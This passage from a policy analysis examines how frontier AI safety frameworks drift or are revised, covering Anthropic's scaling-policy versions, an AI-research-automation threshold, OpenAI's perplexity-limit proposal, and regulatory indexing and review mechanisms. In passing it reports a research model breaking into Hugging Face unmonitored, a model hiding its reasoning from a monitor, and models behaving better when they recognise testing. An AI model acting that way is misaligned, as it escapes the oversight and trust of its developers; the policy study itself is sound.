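| Competitors' safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own if a competitor's are weaker | Anthropic will add stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

The row on competitors matters more than it may seem. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic started from a high level of protection under the old policy and could lower it, whereas under the new one it starts from a lower level and can raise it. If competitors do nothing and Anthropic never gets a clear lead, the new policy leaves it at the lower level.

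Each Risk Report must assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Few companies offer such an assessment. Anthropic must acknowledge a significant risk even if competitors' models would pose much of it anyway. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

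The Roadmap lists safety goals and target dates. Anthropic calls them public goals and "not hard commitments", but says it will grade its own progress and try not to lower a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentioned hacking, which the old policy had listed as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may have decided these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Less than four months later, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because they could help hackers.

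### Anthropic's reasons

In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) argued that the old policy had worked in some respects. It had pushed the company to build better classifiers against biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months.

But the thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so these tests no longer showed whether the risk was low or high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but an ambiguous result would not persuade them.

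Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND had judged the top level of its own security scale "currently not possible" and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Because Anthropic had never defined most of its higher levels, it could have made them easy to satisfy and formally kept its commitment to pause. It said this would have undermined the policy's intent. If it did pause while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

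Williams and Freund report another reason, which bears on the fourth premise of the drift argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. A company in this position can avoid those consequences without changing or misreading its rule, by judging each new model a little too generously and concluding that it falls just short of the threshold.

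A trigger with milder consequences reduces that temptation but gives less protection. Suppose a strict rule would remove 80% of a risk once the company declares the threshold met, and the company declares it on time in 30% of cases. A milder rule would remove 30% of the risk, but the company would declare the threshold met on time in 90% of cases.

Strict rule: 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24  
Milder rule: 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27

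With these invented numbers, the milder rule is slightly better. If the company declared on time in half of cases under the strict rule, that rule would remove 40% of the risk and be clearly better. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on how badly the old incentive distorted its judgment, which only people inside the company could estimate.

### The critics, and a mixed verdict

Many people had understood the commitment to pause as binding. Some complained that Anthropic had let them believe this, and others argued that the commitment had been stronger than Anthropic now suggested. The complaints continued after the company filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

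Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, were mostly negative at first but became more positive as they studied the text. They worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading company would have been a dramatic warning, and a Risk Report in which the company finds the risk too high and then justifies going ahead would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports, and they noted that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

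Comparing Anthropic's real options changed their minds. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the reports on internal models, and pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

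They had thought a pause unlikely even before the rewrite, and the less likely it was, the less protection the public lost. If Anthropic would have honored the commitment in one case out of five, deleting it removed a fifth of the protection the text appeared to promise, which is still a large loss when the harm is a catastrophe. The likelihood of a pause also should not be treated as fixed, since breaking a public promise damages a company's reputation, and the prospect of that damage might have helped persuade Anthropic to pause.

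Williams and Freund thought that a company so worried about its competitors should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive has since done so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), he set out principles for AI legislation and the steps Anthropic had voluntarily taken towards them.

### The threshold for automating AI research

The policy's threshold for AI research shows the effects of revision more clearly than any other. If AI systems can do much of the work of building better AI systems, every other danger may arrive sooner. The first version had no such threshold. Anthropic added one in 2024 and has redefined it repeatedly.

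| Version | When the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | AI can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Lower threshold: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper threshold: a model can dramatically speed up AI progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | As before, but Anthropic clarifies that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
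| 3.4 (July 2026) | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as it would be without AI's help and twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI helped much. Alternatively, models can replace the entire research staff at no more than five times the cost |

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" if a model crossed the lower threshold. The case had to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how the company had reduced them. According to the policy's update page, Anthropic (2026) decided on February 10, 2026, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. The company relied on a survey of its own employees for this decision.

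Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the duty to write the affirmative case. Anthropic still recommends something similar for the whole industry but does not promise to follow it alone. So Anthropic removed the duty by openly revising the policy, just as it was running out of ways to show that the duty did not apply.

Anthropic continued some of the practice after the duty ended. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though it had concluded that the threshold did not require one, and the Risk Reports cover similar material. But people are less likely to notice when a company stops a practice than when it breaks a written commitment.

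The new threshold is also much harder to reach than it may sound. Anthropic's own example starts with a year in which training compute triples and better methods make that compute three times as effective, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled only if a single year brings an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, better methods have to supply the rest:

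81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

AI would have to help researchers find three years' worth of better methods in one year. Doubling their productivity would probably fall well short.

Version 3.4 also ruled out meeting the threshold through AI help that only offsets a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage cuts the yearly gain Anthropic would make without AI from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic reasoned that progress might stay at that speed, while the threshold was meant to catch the start of a runaway acceleration. That is a fair description of the aim, but it leaves out a company that makes steady progress and depends on AI for half of it. The policy has to deal with the danger of sabotage in that company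 under a separate heading.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR reviewed that section of the report with access to a private version. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

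The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, so deciding whether the threshold had been crossed required judgment. On November 6, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra is a colleague of METR's investigators but had not seen the unredacted evidence.

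In the November 2 version of its prospectus, the document that tells investors about a share offering, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it amended the prospectus to say it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner explains that both conclusions can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is going.

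Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that a safety threshold had been met on the basis of a forecast. Evidence of faster progress appears only after the research that produced it, so a company that waits for proof will act late. But Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for anyone to check them, and Zinner found no announcement of the decision in its newsroom or on its policy page. AP (2026) had covered METR's findings on the day they came out, so the acceleration was already public, but the formal decision about the threshold was much easier to miss. Anthropic may have made that decision when it did partly because a company that misleads investors faces legal penalties, which a voluntary framework cannot impose.

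With the threshold met, version 3.4 calls for Anthropic to:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, including suspicious behavior by staff and by AI systems
- test systematically how Claude behaves and whether its tests would reveal bad behavior
- make its internal search for jailbreaks better than the combined efforts of its bug bounty participants
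- publish Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

Nothing on this list requires a pause or an argument that the models are safe. Anthropic had already started the security projects by April, and it recorded the goal on jailbreaks as complete in October, ahead of the January deadline. These measures are useful, and a good policy should encourage finishing them early. But because some of this work was already under way or complete, the November declaration changed less than a reader of the 2023 policy would have expected.

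The outside review is the firmest new obligation, but its scope is uncertain. It is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. If the threshold is met only because of models Anthropic expects to build, the company could argue that no current model qualifies. Anthropic uses the same definition in its promise to delay development until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which it will rarely have in a close race.

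Mowshowitz reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, the threshold measures success at Anthropic's main business goal. The people who decide which restrictions to attach to it know that any serious one would do the company great commercial harm.

For this threshold, then, revision explains the loss better than drift does. If Anthropic had left version 2.2 unchanged, it would have had to do more as its models improved, and an affirmative case would probably be due by now. It might not be, though, because AI could double the pace of research by helping everyone a little, without any model being able to replace a junior researcher. Drift did contribute earlier, because the tests for the old threshold stopped giving clear results as models improved, which was one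 of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the rule.

### What twelve frameworks promise

One company's history cannot show how common this is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each company on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how the company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it supervises the whole process. Each of the 780 scores comes with the quotations it is based on and a suggested improvement.

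Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. The gap between the best practices and the median company was widest in governance, where they scored 75% and 20%. In risk analysis, the best practices scored only 28%, which suggests that the methods are immature.

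The scores involve subjective judgment, and they measure only whether a commitment appears in the document, which is weak evidence of the commitment's quality or of what the company does in practice. Comparing a three-year-old field with nuclear power is also a severe test, as the study acknowledges.

Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. If a company doesn't list its changes and explain them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. This supports the rival explanation, but it also weakens the idea that revision is always visible. Although anyone may compare the old and new versions, few people will read two long documents to find the changes.

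The low scores also suggest that much of the protection may never have existed. No company scored 25% or more for stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development. A company that has promised only to consider a pause can decide against one without revising its framework, reinterpreting it or waiting for it to go out of date.

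### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI's experience fits the drift argument better than Anthropic's does, and it is very close to the textbook definition of drift. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Constantin reported that the company had not been monitoring the research model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

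OpenAI required new monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models, starting with those about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It did this before rewriting its framework, so its practice was stricter than its written rules until it revised them to match.

The rewritten framework was still unfinished in late September. In November OpenAI published its controls for research, internal use and release under another title. These controls do much of what the rewrite was supposed to do and may turn out to be that rewrite. But until OpenAI says how they relate to the older document, outsiders cannot be sure which of that document's commitments, such as the instruction to halt development of a Critical model, are still in force.

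### When a weaker rule is a better rule

Deleting a sentence does not always reduce protection. Some of Anthropic's early rules were mistakes, which the company discovered by trying to follow them.

Version 1.0 treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for ASL-3. Anthropic later explained that it had wanted a threshold in place while it learned more, and had since concluded that the abilities it first described did not call for such strong safeguards. Testing every three months led its teams to rush when they could have been improving their methods. Nobody knew how to measure the sixfold safety margin, though it sounded rigorous. A rule like that gives the public false confidence and gets staff used to complying only partly.

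Giving up fixed tests in 2024 protected the policy against drift. If Anthropic had kept the tests it chose in 2023, they would probably all be saturated by now. But the change also gave the company more discretion over what counts as evidence. Later revisions took some discretion away. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and since July Anthropic has had to disclose when it has redacted something. The July version also weakened another check by reducing the number of employees guaranteed an unredacted copy from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people.

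The stated reason for a change helps show whether the change is healthy. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could calculate it, which would be a good reason however burdensome the margin was. It dropped the commitment to pause largely because being the only company to keep it would hurt Anthropic and might not help. That argument may also be correct, but a company will find it persuasive even if it is wrong, so it needs more scrutiny from people with nothing to gain from the change.

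Timing also helps show why a company relaxed a rule. A company that relaxes a rule years before it applies has probably learned something about the rule, but if it does so only weeks before, the burden of complying is an equally good explanation. The single-footnote change of May 2025 and the removal of the lower research threshold in February 2026 both came shortly before the rules would have applied. Both changes may have been justified, but only Anthropic judged whether they were.

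Readers can at least follow most of these changes, because Anthropic keeps the old versions online and records its reasons. After the May 2026 revision, its update page linked to marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, showing what the company added and deleted, but listed none for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, but Anthropic could have published a table showing what became of each old commitment. Instead, it left GovAI's researchers to piece much of that together themselves.

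## Automatic updating and mandated review

Anthropic decides for itself when to revise its policy, and it relaxed two of its rules shortly before they would have applied. Rule-makers can instead decide in advance how a rule will change, and the rule stays in force in the meantime. They can tie a number in the rule to something measurable, let a regulator change that number, or require someone to re-examine the rule on a schedule.

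### Indexing a number

Indexing ties a threshold to a measured quantity so that it changes automatically. The usual formula is:

new threshold = original threshold × (index now / index at the start)

The American limit on what one person can give a candidate for federal office shows the effect of automatic updating. The limit had been $1,000 since 1976. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 raised it to $2,000 and tied it to consumer prices. The Federal Election Commission recalculates it every two years, and it has reached $3,500 for the 2025–2026 elections without another vote in Congress. The same law did not index the limit for most political action committees, which pool money from donors, and that limit is still $5,000.

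Indexing preserves whatever level it starts from. In 2002, the limit would have had to exceed $3,000 to make up for inflation. Congress indexed a lower limit, which locked in a stricter rule, in real terms, than the original. A legislature that indexes an AI threshold after years without updating it will also lock in the accumulated drift unless it corrects the number first.

A price index also corrects only for prices. *Litigating Policy Drift* points out that campaign methods, voters' habits and technology changed along with the cost of airtime, so the same sum came to mean something different. Since 2010, court rulings have let outside groups raise and spend unlimited amounts to support a candidate, as long as they act independently of the campaign. Rich donors can therefore legally get around the contribution limit, even though it has kept pace with inflation.

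### Export limits on supercomputers

American officials updated their export limits for powerful computers through individual decisions rather than a formula. They restricted these exports because foreign militaries could use the machines to design weapons. They measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the speed above which an exporter needed a license to sell to military buyers in about 50 countries, including China and Russia.

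| Date of decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| In force from 1996 | 2,000 | 1 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 3.25 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 6.25 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 14 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 42.5 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 95 |

At first the updates came too late. A 1997 law gave Congress 180 days to consider each increase, so the higher limit announced in July 1999 did not take effect for military buyers until January 2000. By then, ordinary desktop computers had passed the old limit, and Apple was boasting in advertisements that the government classified its new computer as a weapon. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days.

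Officials raised the limit mainly because computers at the old level had become too common to control. But a 2,000-MTOPS machine was as useful for designing a weapon in 2002 as it had been in 1996. The updates kept the rule workable and spared exporters pointless paperwork, but the rule no longer covered the original danger.

The measure also became outdated. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the controls were ineffective because a buyer could link many uncontrolled computers into one powerful system. The government raised the limit twice more before it replaced the measure in 2006.

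### What an AI threshold could follow

Indexing can keep an AI rule covering either the same ability or the leading developers. To cover the same ability, a legislature would divide its compute threshold each year by the rate of algorithmic progress. To cover the leading developers, it could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. That threshold would rise about fivefold a year, along with frontier training compute.

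These formulas quickly produce different results. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, a threshold based on ability falls to a ninth of its starting value in two years, while one based on the largest training run rises 25-fold. If both started at the same number, they would then differ by a factor of 225.

The EU's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to other models, as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, but its compute threshold is fixed. Indexing the threshold to the largest training runs would fit the definition better. However, a model that can help build a weapon would then escape the strictest duties once enough better models existed, even though it would be just as dangerous.

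Heim and Koessler judge that capability tests, direct estimates of risk and "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods, all track danger more closely than raw compute does. But these are much harder to measure, and Heim and Koessler want a first filter that regulators can apply easily and early.

| Possible index | What it would keep constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
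| Estimated algorithmic progress | Roughly, the ability the rule covers | Estimates of the rate differ widely |
| Share of the largest training run | Coverage of the leading developers | Cheap but dangerous models escape, and developers often keep the figure secret |
| Score on a set of capability tests | The measured ability the rule covers | Nobody knows the score until after training, and tests saturate |
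| Pretraining loss | The quality of the model after its main training phase | It misses later training, and developers can make it look worse |

Who calculates the index also matters. A government statistical agency publishes the consumer price index, and neither candidates nor donors control it. AI has no equivalent, and outside groups such as Epoch AI often have to estimate the figures. The European Commission is better placed than most to build an index, because developers must notify it about models above the threshold and it could use that confidential data.

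### The perplexity proposal

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure for a more ambitious kind of rule, one that limits how capable a model may become. The measure is perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If p is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(p)  
perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning.

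*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures even though they would help competitors. He suggested common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

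On November 30, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

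Altman and Brockman would tie the limit to progress in safety rather than to the best existing model. A limit tied to the best model would rise whenever a better one appeared, so it would never slow anyone down. But a fair index must be able to lower the limit as well as raise it. If a new model can hide its reasoning from a monitor, as Astra could when OpenAI told it to, people's ability to monitor AI has declined, and the limit should arguably tighten.

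Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of having no limits at all. That criticism is too harsh if the companies later agree on numbers, but a limit they can loosen themselves, with nobody checking, would not restrain them much.

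Perplexity has an advantage over training compute because progress in pretraining doesn't weaken a perplexity limit the way it weakens a compute threshold. If better methods let a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model still reaches the perplexity limit.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, describes these drawbacks in detail.

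Pretraining loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and this is the drawback with the clearest evidence. The table compares four OpenAI models. Its capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

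A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

An unchanged perplexity limit would therefore also lose protective force over time. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast by studying reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among those with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as at the frontier of such models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would allow roughly as much progress as one year without a limit. Ivanov is unsure it would hold, because companies facing a limit would put more effort into methods the limit does not cover.

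Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by making its loss look worse. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train the model partly on a different objective, without harming the finished product. To get a worse score on capability tests, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

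Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of evading a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would also be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but might struggle to tell whether a company had adopted another unusual training objective to evade the limit or because it worked better.

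The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies toward heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. Anthropic compared four recent models that went through later training at about the same time, and the misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is preliminary. The largest model was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being observed. Stronger pretraining may also let a model do more of its reasoning without showing it.

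Any schedule for loosening a perplexity limit could quickly become outdated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If the industry had agreed in 2025 to let the limit fall at the old rate, OpenAI would have used up seven years of scheduled reductions in one year.

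Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect the industry to notice blatant gaming and amend the standard. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, then advance suddenly when it loosened or someone broke it. They would therefore also restrict research on new pretraining methods.

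Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores, tests of whether models can escape monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check companies' unreleased models. Amodei includes such evaluators among his principles for legislation. This combination is harder to game, but it cannot run as an automatic formula because somebody has to decide what to do when the measures disagree.

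### Letting a regulator change the number

A legislature can delegate that decision. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold and add other benchmarks when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission must consult experts from the member states. Its change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by another three months.

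A change by the Commission takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. This reverses the usual status-quo bias, since an ordinary amendment needs approval from both. The Commission's power to make these changes initially lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal.

Yet the Commission has had this power since August 2024 and had not committed to using it by April 2026. Delegation makes a change easier but does not require one. The phrase "when necessary" sets no date, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. Delegated power is also open to conversion, because an official could move a safety threshold to help a favored company.

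Under California's SB 53, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions. The legislature must pass a new law to make them.

### Who must review what

A review duty requires someone to reexamine a rule even if nobody has asked for a change. The table lists the main review duties in AI rules.

| Rule | Who reviews | What they review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
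| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | European Commission | The lists of banned and high-risk uses | Yearly |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | European Commission | The whole Act | By August 2, 2029, then every four years |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company that signs | Its own framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate |
| California SB 53 | Each large developer | Its own framework | Yearly |
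| California SB 53 | Department of Technology | Who and what counts as a "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | By January 1, 2027, then yearly |
| New York RAISE Act | Each large developer | Its own framework | Yearly |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor | Large developers | Yearly from 2028 |

The EU's yearly review does not cover the compute threshold, the part of the Act that is most clearly out of date. A review every four years would be far too slow for it, because if algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls 81-fold over four years.

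California's review of its definitions addresses policy drift more directly. The department must consider technological developments and the scientific literature, and look for definitions that companies can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify. It then reports to the legislature.

The department, whose first report is due within weeks, has important new evidence to consider. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, as 机器之心 reported. If his figures are based on SB 53's method of counting compute, these models are not frontier models under Californian law, and Anthropic does not have to publish the information about them that the law requires for each new frontier model. Since June, Anthropic has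 been calling for a 10^25 threshold for large developers. Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 in a single run.

However, SB 53 does not require the legislature to respond to the report or hold a vote, and the old definitions stay in force if the legislature does nothing.

The duty on companies has a similar weakness. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but one that reviews its framework and changes nothing does not have to publish anything. SB 53's penalties cover failing to publish required documents and breaking one's own framework, but do not explicitly cover skipping the yearly review. The review may still be enforceable indirectly, because each framework must describe how the company will revisit it and what will trigger an update, so a company that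 ignored its own schedule could be breaking its framework.

An audit checks whether a company follows its framework, so an auditor in Illinois can find that a company does everything its framework promises even if those promises no longer fit its models. Audits could still help with policy drift if auditors also report which tests have saturated and which definitions have caused problems.

Companies can set themselves tighter schedules than the laws require, as Anthropic does for its Risk Reports. But they can also fall behind schedule, as OpenAI did with its framework update before Astra reached the Critical level.

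### Whether reviews work in other fields

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), McCray, Oye and Petersen looked for American programs that had committed in advance to gathering new evidence and revising their rules in response, and found few. Ziosi and colleagues similarly describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later rules.

American air-quality standards are one of the best-known examples of mandated review. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must review its limits on six common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The EPA has often been late, and its decisions on particle pollution came in 1997, 2006, 2012 and 2020.

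Lead was the worst case. The EPA set a limit of 1.5 micrograms per cubic meter of air in 1978 and did not change it for 30 years, although scientists were learning that lead harms children at much lower levels than they had thought. At least five review deadlines passed in that time. An environmental group sued in 2004, a court ordered the agency to finish a review, and in 2008 the EPA cut the limit to 0.15 micrograms.

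The review duty gave outsiders a way to force a decision, since the group would have had no case without the deadlines. The decision reduced the limit by 90% but took far too long, and a similar delay would make an AI rule useless.

Section 610 of the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 has a weaker record. It requires federal agencies to review, within ten years, each rule that significantly affects many small businesses and other small organizations. Agencies must consider how much technology and economic conditions have changed, which is close to a general duty to look for drift. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office studied reviews at nine agencies and found that those required by law usually led to no change in the rule, while those that agencies chose to do led to action more often.

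Agencies probably choose to review rules they already suspect are faulty, which would explain some of the difference. Keeping a rule can also be the right decision. But section 610 lets each agency judge its own work, and the reviews it requires focus mainly on reducing burdens on small organizations. An agency could therefore comply fully without checking whether a rule still protects the public.

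### What makes a review effective

Outside review helps if the reviewers stay independent. In 2018 the EPA disbanded the panel of outside experts helping to review the particle standards, and in 2020 it kept the existing limits. Under the next administration, with a new advisory committee, it cut the main limit on fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024. The agency's leadership had also changed, so the new committee does not fully explain the cut. Still, an official who can replace the reviewers can influence what they find. Most AI framework reviews are even less independent, because companies review their own frameworks.

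Publication lets outsiders object. The EPA publishes the scientific committee's advice, so the public can see when the agency's head rejects it, and a court can ask why. A Californian company that publishes only its changes gives outsiders much less basis for objecting. It could also publish a short statement each year on which parts of its framework it examined and why it kept them.

An event can also trigger a review. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not regulate airlines itself, investigates and publishes recommendations. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a review when a company has reason to think its framework is inadequate, but the company makes that judgment itself. Under SB 53, an incident report does not trigger an early review of the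 law's definitions. The state could also use other triggers, such as a leading model trained below the compute threshold or a test that every new model passes.

The strongest evidence may be for a default that takes effect if nobody decides. In 1984 Congress banned companies from disposing of hazardous wastes on land unless the EPA first set treatment standards for them. The deadline for the last group of wastes was May 8, 1990, and the EPA issued the standards that day. The same agency left its lead limit unchanged for 30 years, but missing this deadline would have shut down a common way of disposing of waste, so industry wanted the agency to finish on time.

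These are only a few cases, and the waste law differed from the Clean Air Act in other ways. But the mechanism is easy to apply to AI. A state could provide that its compute threshold falls to 10^25 on a set date unless officials publish a reasoned decision to set another number. The largest developers, which have the most lobbyists, would then have a reason to want a decision. Officials might rush that decision, or the default might burden small developers for no benefit, so the state would have to choose the default carefully.

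### More chances to weaken a rule

Every review also gives lobbyists another opportunity to weaken the rule. If they had a 10% chance of success at each review, their chance of succeeding at least once in ten years would be 19% with a review every five years (1 − 0.9^2) and 65% with yearly reviews (1 − 0.9^10). Companies can afford to send experts to every review, while a public interest group may manage only some of them.

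The cases above give this objection some support. Computer makers lobbied for higher export limits, and officials only ever raised them. Political pressure has also favored raising SB 53's revenue threshold and the EU's compute threshold.

But air-quality reviews have mostly made the limits stricter, despite heavy lobbying. One likely reason is that Congress fixed the purpose and let only the numbers change. The standards must protect public health with an adequate margin of safety, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the EPA may not consider costs when it sets them. A company that wants a weaker standard has to argue that the air would still be safe. This makes the limits harder to weaken, but doesn't guarantee they will last. In November 2025, under another new administration, the EPA asked a court to strike down its own 2024 limit on fine particles.

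Lobbyists can also weaken protection when a rule is never reviewed. If an unchanged rule is losing force, the companies that benefit only have to block amendments, as employers did with the ERISA exemption. Frequent review would therefore do more good than harm for a compute threshold that misses a growing number of dangerous models each year. But a yearly review of a rule that stays effective without updates, such as Anthropic's requirement that dangerous machines have independent limits on speed and force, would mostly create chances to weaken it. Legislators can limit scheduled reviews to the numbers, definitions and tests they expect to go out of date.

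## Sunset clauses

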